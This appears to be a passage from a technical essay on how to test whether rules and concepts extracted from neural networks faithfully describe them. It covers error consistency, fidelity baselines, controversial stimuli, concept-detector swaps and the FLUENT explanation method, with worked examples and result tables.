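Since any good rule agrees with a good network on most pictures, the network's errors are more informative. Much of the agreement follows from high accuracy alone. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a comparison of people and vision models, calculates that two classifiers with 95% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 90.5% of pictures even if their mistakes are independent. Error consistency subtracts this chance agreement:

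```
κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)
```

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, and agreement means that both are right or both are wrong. In the example, κ is 0.13 for rule A and 0.57 for rule B. κ is 0 for the rule that is always right, although that rule has the highest fidelity of the three.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) explain in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that if two classifiers are equally accurate, κ equals the share of answers that one classifier would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the observed agreement. They also warn that κ cannot be high if the accuracies differ a lot, and that estimates of it are noisy. With 400 test pictures, the 95% confidence interval is still about 0.2 wide, and it is wider for classifiers that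 are nearly always right. Each of the Picasso networks made fewer than 20 errors on the 1,998 test pictures, too few for a good estimate, but a program generates these pictures, so a researcher could make 100,000 more.

Researchers should also measure fidelity on pictures not used to learn the rules, which Finzel and colleagues do not appear to have done for CoReX.

Another easy check is to compare the rule with a trivial baseline. If a network labels 95% of tissue slides "healthy", the rule "always healthy" has a fidelity of 95%. A more demanding baseline would be the rules that the same rule learner produces from the correct labels instead of the network's labels. If these rules match the network equally well, the original rules contain nothing specific to this network.

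*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it can matter to hold the correct answer fixed. The paper tests whether one language model can stand in for another whose internals researchers cannot inspect. On yes-or-no questions about short texts, one pair of models had scores with an r² of 0.66 (the share of the variance in one model's scores that the other's explain). When the questions were split by correct answer, r² fell to 0.42 in one group and 0.35 in the other, so much of the agreement came from both models' scores tracking the correct answer.

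Chlenski and colleagues also deleted one sentence at a time and compared how the models' scores changed. Across all pairs of eleven models, the median r² was 0.72 for the scores and 0.45 for these changes, so models that agreed on the answer often relied on different sentences. The gap narrowed when the researchers held the correct answer fixed and reversed for questions that both models got right. An extracted rule can be tested in the same way, by covering the nose in many pictures and checking whether the network's label changes when the rule's does.

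Rerunning the procedure shows how much a rule depends on chance. In the Picasso study, the average vector for eyes in VGG-16 had a cosine similarity of about 0.80 with the vectors from single runs, compared with 0.98 in ResNeXt-50. Rabold and colleagues report only one set of rules per network. Repeating the whole procedure with other example pictures would show whether the new rules contain the same conditions.

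Even when rules are stable and have perfect fidelity, other rules may match the network equally well. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) compares two methods that extract rules from networks for graphs (points connected by lines). On one artificial data set, both methods reached 100% fidelity, one with six rules and the other with four, so fidelity can't decide between them. On a set of linked scientific papers, 77 rules from one method matched the network on 90.7% of cases, while 318 rules from the other matched it on only 78.6%, so the smaller set is better on both fidelity and length.

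*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) calls a set of rules exhaustive if only one function satisfies all of them. Even an exhaustive set does not determine how the network computes that function. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore distinguishes explanations that match a network's behaviour from those that also match its internal mechanism.

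Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) combine several checks in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, which examines three networks that label the rows of a table after receiving other rows with their labels. All three were about 86% accurate, but different rules described them. TabPFNv2's rule is a vote among the labelled rows, weighted by the attention they receive in one layer. TabICLv2's rule is to choose the class whose average vector is closest.

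A rule had to pass four tests on a data set:

- Its probabilities correlate with the network's at 0.85 or more.
- Its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the network's.
- On new rows, its answers agree with the network's at a κ of at least 0.8, here computed from the labels instead of the errors.
- It still holds after an intervention that keeps only the parts of the network that the rule mentions.

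The rule for TabPFNv2 passed on 40 of 49 data sets and the one for TabICLv2 on 43. Neither rule worked for the other network. Voting was 80% accurate with TabPFNv2's internal numbers but 47% accurate with TabICLv2's. When Biloš and colleagues made TabPFNv2 attend equally to all rows in the important layer, its accuracy fell from 87% to 49%. These results are much stronger evidence than fidelity alone, but Biloš and colleagues present the rules as descriptions of what the networks do with their inputs and don't claim that the networks compute them internally.

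### Pictures that separate rival rules

If two rules agree on all the test pictures, a researcher can look for other pictures on which they disagree. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) did this in *Controversial stimuli* with networks as rival models of human vision. Nine classifiers of handwritten digits were nearly perfect on ordinary digits, so the researchers could not use those digits to tell which classifier was most like a person. Instead, they adjusted random noise until one classifier labelled it a 7 and another labelled it a 3. At least one of the two must be wrong about what people see in such a picture.

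Thirty people judged 720 of these pictures and 100 ordinary digits. A classifier that models how each digit is drawn predicted their judgements best, although no classifier predicted them fully. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) reports a similar result for faces. It compared six models of how similar two faces look to people. Random pairs of faces could not separate the models, but pairs chosen so that the models' predictions differed could.

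The same idea works when the rivals are rules and the subject is a network instead of people. Both "the nose is above the mouth" and "the mouth is low in the picture" fit the ordinary Picasso faces. Moving the whole face can make one rule true and the other false. Suppose the picture is 224 pixels high, the nose is normally 110 pixels from the top and the mouth 150, and "low" means more than 130 pixels from the top.

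| Picture | Nose | Mouth | "Nose above mouth" | "Mouth low in the picture" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal face | 110 | 150 | face | face |
| Normal face, moved up by 40 | 70 | 110 | face | not a face |
| Nose and mouth exchanged | 150 | 110 | not a face | not a face |
| Exchanged, then moved down by 40 | 190 | 150 | not a face | face |

This test is a proposal, and Rabold and colleagues did not run it. A network trained only on centred faces might give every moved picture a low score because it is unfamiliar, so it would be better to move the faces by several distances and compare the scores of normal and exchanged faces at each one. The results favour the relation if the normal face always scores higher, and the position of the mouth if the exchanged face scores higher once it has moved down.

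Position is a serious alternative explanation even for ResNeXt-50. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, found that such networks can use position, even though averaging each of the last maps before classifying seems to discard it. They placed the same small picture in the top left or bottom right corner of a black frame and trained networks to tell which corner it was in. A single convolutional layer, followed by taking the largest value in the whole map, solved this perfectly.

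The edges cause this. A filter's response to a pattern can appear a few pixels above and to the left of it. If the pattern is in the top left corner, the response falls outside the map and is lost, but in the bottom right corner it remains. In deep networks the effect reaches far inwards. A ResNet-18 could still distinguish the two locations 128 pixels from the edge, and in a picture 224 pixels wide, every pixel is within 112 pixels of an edge.

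Kayhan and van Gemert also designed a test much like the one for faces. In the training pictures, red is to the left of green in the upper part of the image, and green is to the left of red in the lower part. One test set keeps this arrangement and another swaps the upper and lower parts. A network that uses only the order of the colours should do equally well on both.

A network that passes the face test might still be responding to a fixed template, with a nose exactly 40 pixels above a mouth, anywhere in the picture. Moving the mouth slightly lower would test this, because it changes the distance but not the relation. *MindSet* (2024), a collection of psychological experiments for testing networks, uses simple shapes to compare changes that preserve a relation with changes that alter it. People are more likely to confuse an object with an altered version if the moved part keeps its relation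 to the other parts. An earlier study cited in *MindSet* found that two standard CNNs treated both kinds of change alike.

Other studies suggest that the answer depends on the network and the data. According to *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* (2022), CNNs can learn how features are arranged, but only up to an intermediate scale, and do not use an object's global shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) measured how sensitive 86 networks were to the arrangement of an object's parts, and found that ImageNet accuracy did not fully explain the differences between them. A high task score is therefore weak evidence that a network uses relations.

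### Whether the concepts mean what their names say

A rule about noses is misleading if its nose detector responds to something else. This can easily happen when the detector is trained after the network, as false-positive concept vectors show. In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) test for a related problem.

Such a model has a concept detector and a classification head, which computes the label from the detected concepts. If the two are trained together, the detector's outputs can come to represent something other than the concepts they are named after. For example, the detector could use its output for "small" to signal "red circle", as long as the head learns to interpret it that way. The explanation "because it is small" would then be wrong even when the label is right.

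Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez looked for such codes by training several models separately and connecting the detector of one to the head of another. If "small" means small in both models, the swap should do little harm. They tried this on artificial pictures with ten concepts and five classes, varying the weight given to the concept labels in training.

| Weight of the concept labels | Accuracy with the detector's own head | Accuracy with another model's head | Agreement with the concept labels |
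|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

Random guessing among five classes would give 20% accuracy. The models with the lowest weight were therefore almost perfect at their task, although their concepts meant almost nothing. Training one detector with five heads, each given a random selection of the concepts, made a private code harder to maintain. At a weight of 0.1, this raised the accuracy after the exchange from 26% to 49%, but agreement with the concept labels rose only from 57% to 62%.

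On the bird photographs in CUB, with a weight of 1, the exchange lowered average accuracy only slightly, from 70.7% to 70.2%. Individual concepts could still fail on individual photographs. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, five detectors gave probabilities between 0.02 and 0.99 for grey legs, and the model classified the bird as a shiny cowbird.

The test only compares detectors with each other, so it misses errors they all share. For example, all of them might use the head as a sign of the wings, an error Saralajew and colleagues found in CUB. Exchanging the detectors would then change nothing.

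The idea could also help with extracted rules. A researcher could learn rules with one set of concept detectors, then apply those rules with another set trained on different pictures. A large drop in fidelity would suggest that the rules depend on quirks of the original detectors.

### Explaining a picture or explaining a network

Some systems use rules to explain what is in a picture, and these rules need not describe the classifier. FLUENT, introduced in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026), is a clear example. Experts write the rules, and FLUENT chooses the one that best fits a photograph. One rule is that a green metallic sweat bee has a green head and thorax and pollen on its hind legs, but no fuzzy body and no dense hair on its hind legs.

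It uses the classifier's label and the outputs of separately trained concept predictors, and it takes into account how often each of them is wrong. The score of rule r is

```
w(r) = P(predicted label | label of r)
       × Σ Π P(predicted cᵢ | cᵢ) · P(cᵢ)

confidence in r = w(r) / (sum of w over all rules)
```

The product covers the concepts cᵢ that the rule mentions, and P(cᵢ) is the frequency of each concept's value. The sum covers every combination of values that makes the rule true, which matters for rules containing "or".

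An invented example has two rules, "green bee if green and not fuzzy" and "bumble bee if fuzzy and not green". For one picture, the classifier outputs "green bee", and the concept predictors output both "green" and "fuzzy". The classifier outputs "green bee" for 90% of green bees and 20% of bumble bees. The green predictor outputs "green" for 90% of green bees and 10% of others, and the fuzzy predictor outputs "fuzzy" for 80% of fuzzy bees and 30% of others. Each concept is present in half of the pictures.

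```
w(green bee)  = 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.5) × (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.061
w(bumble bee) = 0.2 × (0.1 × 0.5) × (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.004
```

The confidence in the rule for green bees is 0.061 / 0.065, or about 94%. The fuzziness predictor's output contradicts this rule but has little effect, because that predictor gives many false alarms. Each further concept multiplies the score by a number below 1, so FLUENT can favour short rules. FLUENT also assumes that exactly one rule is true of every picture.

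Mirhaji and colleagues tested FLUENT with 12 networks, using artificial pictures with six rules and photographs of three groups of bees with one rule each. For four of the networks, the table compares the classifier's accuracy with the accuracy of the label that belongs to the chosen rule.

| Network | Artificial: classifier | Artificial: rule | Bees: classifier | Bees: rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
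| ResNet-50 | 39.0% | 85.3% | 91.2% | 87.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 99.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 85.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 97.7% | 84.3% |
| Swin-B | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.7% | 98.2% |

The first row shows the difference between the two kinds of explanation. The rule's label was right for 85.3% of the pictures and the classifier's for 39.0%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 46.3% of them. Most of these rules explained the pictures well, but their fidelity to the classifier was at most 53.7%. Mirhaji and colleagues state that the chosen rule does not reconstruct the classifier's internal process.

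On the bees, the rule's label was less accurate than the classifier's for all 12 networks, by 1.5 to 21.8 percentage points. Every bee in a group had the same concept labels, so choosing the right rule for a test photograph does not show that the rule's concepts were visible in it. With ConvNeXt V2-L, FLUENT chose the right rule for only 86% of the bees, although its average confidence was 97%.

FLUENT could be very useful to someone learning to identify bees. Someone who wants to know why the classifier made a mistake needs rules that make the same mistake.

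### Ratings by bird experts

People's opinions of explanations raise the same issue. Finzel and colleagues trained classifiers to separate Brewer's and vesper sparrows from fox and song sparrows, and one pair of blackbird species from another. Four people with experience in ornithology, birdwatching or bird photography then ranked four kinds of explanation by usefulness: a heatmap, a rule in words, CoReX's combination of both, and an official description of the species.

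The four raters ranked the combined explanations and the official descriptions above heatmaps or words alone. Finzel and colleagues measured the raters' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.70 for sparrows, 0.18 for blackbirds and 0.44 overall. On the scale Finzel and colleagues cite, anything below 0.67 is low, so the preference is reasonably consistent for sparrows and very uncertain for blackbirds. With so few raters, one person's taste also has a large effect on the results.

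The experts ranked the official descriptions highly, even though a field guide contains no information about the classifier. They probably valued a good account of how the birds differ, and CoReX's explanations may have ranked highly for the same reason. A high rating therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an explanation describes the classifier accurately.

Asking people to predict or diagnose the network's behaviour is a better test. The larger study of Concept Relevance Propagation did this with its question about the black border. Mirhaji and colleagues leave user studies of FLUENT to future work, but propose measuring how well people understand and perform a task, compared with a group that gets no explanation.

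### One question for all three methods

Suppose we want to know whether VGG-16 calls a Picasso picture a face because the nose is above the mouth.

A probe would test whether a layer contains this relation. We could train it only on scrambled pictures, which all have the same correct label, so that it cannot succeed by reading off the answer. Two eyes, a nose and a mouth can be scrambled in 11 ways. In 4 of them the nose is above the mouth, and in all 4 it is in one of the two top places. A probe that only checked whether the nose was at the top would be right for 9 of the 11 arrangements, or 82% of the pictures if all are equally common. An accuracy of 82% would therefore not be evidence for the relation, and we would need to test the probe on pictures with noses and mouths in new places.

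We could use a concept vector to test whether the relation matters. We would take the average activations for pictures with the relation and subtract the average for scrambled pictures without it. We would then erase this direction and see whether the score for "face" falls on normal faces. The vector has the same weakness as the probe, since it also contains "nose at the top". If the score fell, we would know that the network uses something along this direction, but not that it compares the nose with the mouth.

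The extracted rule for VGG-16 already includes this condition. It states the relation explicitly, which the vector cannot do. It predicts the network's label for almost every ordinary test picture, but so does a rule about fixed positions. The extracted rule is therefore most useful here for predicting the labels of moved faces, because those predictions can prove it wrong.

Direct comparisons usually cover only part of this range. *AxBench* (2025) compares ways of detecting 500 concepts in a language model's activations, but includes no extracted rules. Linear probes and differences of means were among the best methods, with no significant difference between them, and both clearly beat ordinary sparse autoencoders. The simplest methods are therefore a sensible start for detecting a concept with labelled examples.

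| | Probe | Concept vector | Extracted rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | inputs with and without the concept, including new ones for testing | sometimes only 10–20 examples, plus contrasting inputs | masks or names for every concept; the network supplies the class labels |
| Output | accuracy for one concept in one layer | a direction and its effect on a label's score | readable conditions for a label, with their fidelity |
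| Claim it can support | the layer contains information that predicts the concept | after an intervention, that changing this direction changes the output | the conditions predict the network's answers on similar inputs |
| Typical failure | it detects a road instead of a car | it mixes the concept with others that occur alongside it | it matches the network only because both are usually right |
| Cost | low: one run over the inputs and a small classifier | low to moderate: repeated training and more runs of the later layers | high: detectors for all the concepts, facts about their relations and a search for rules |
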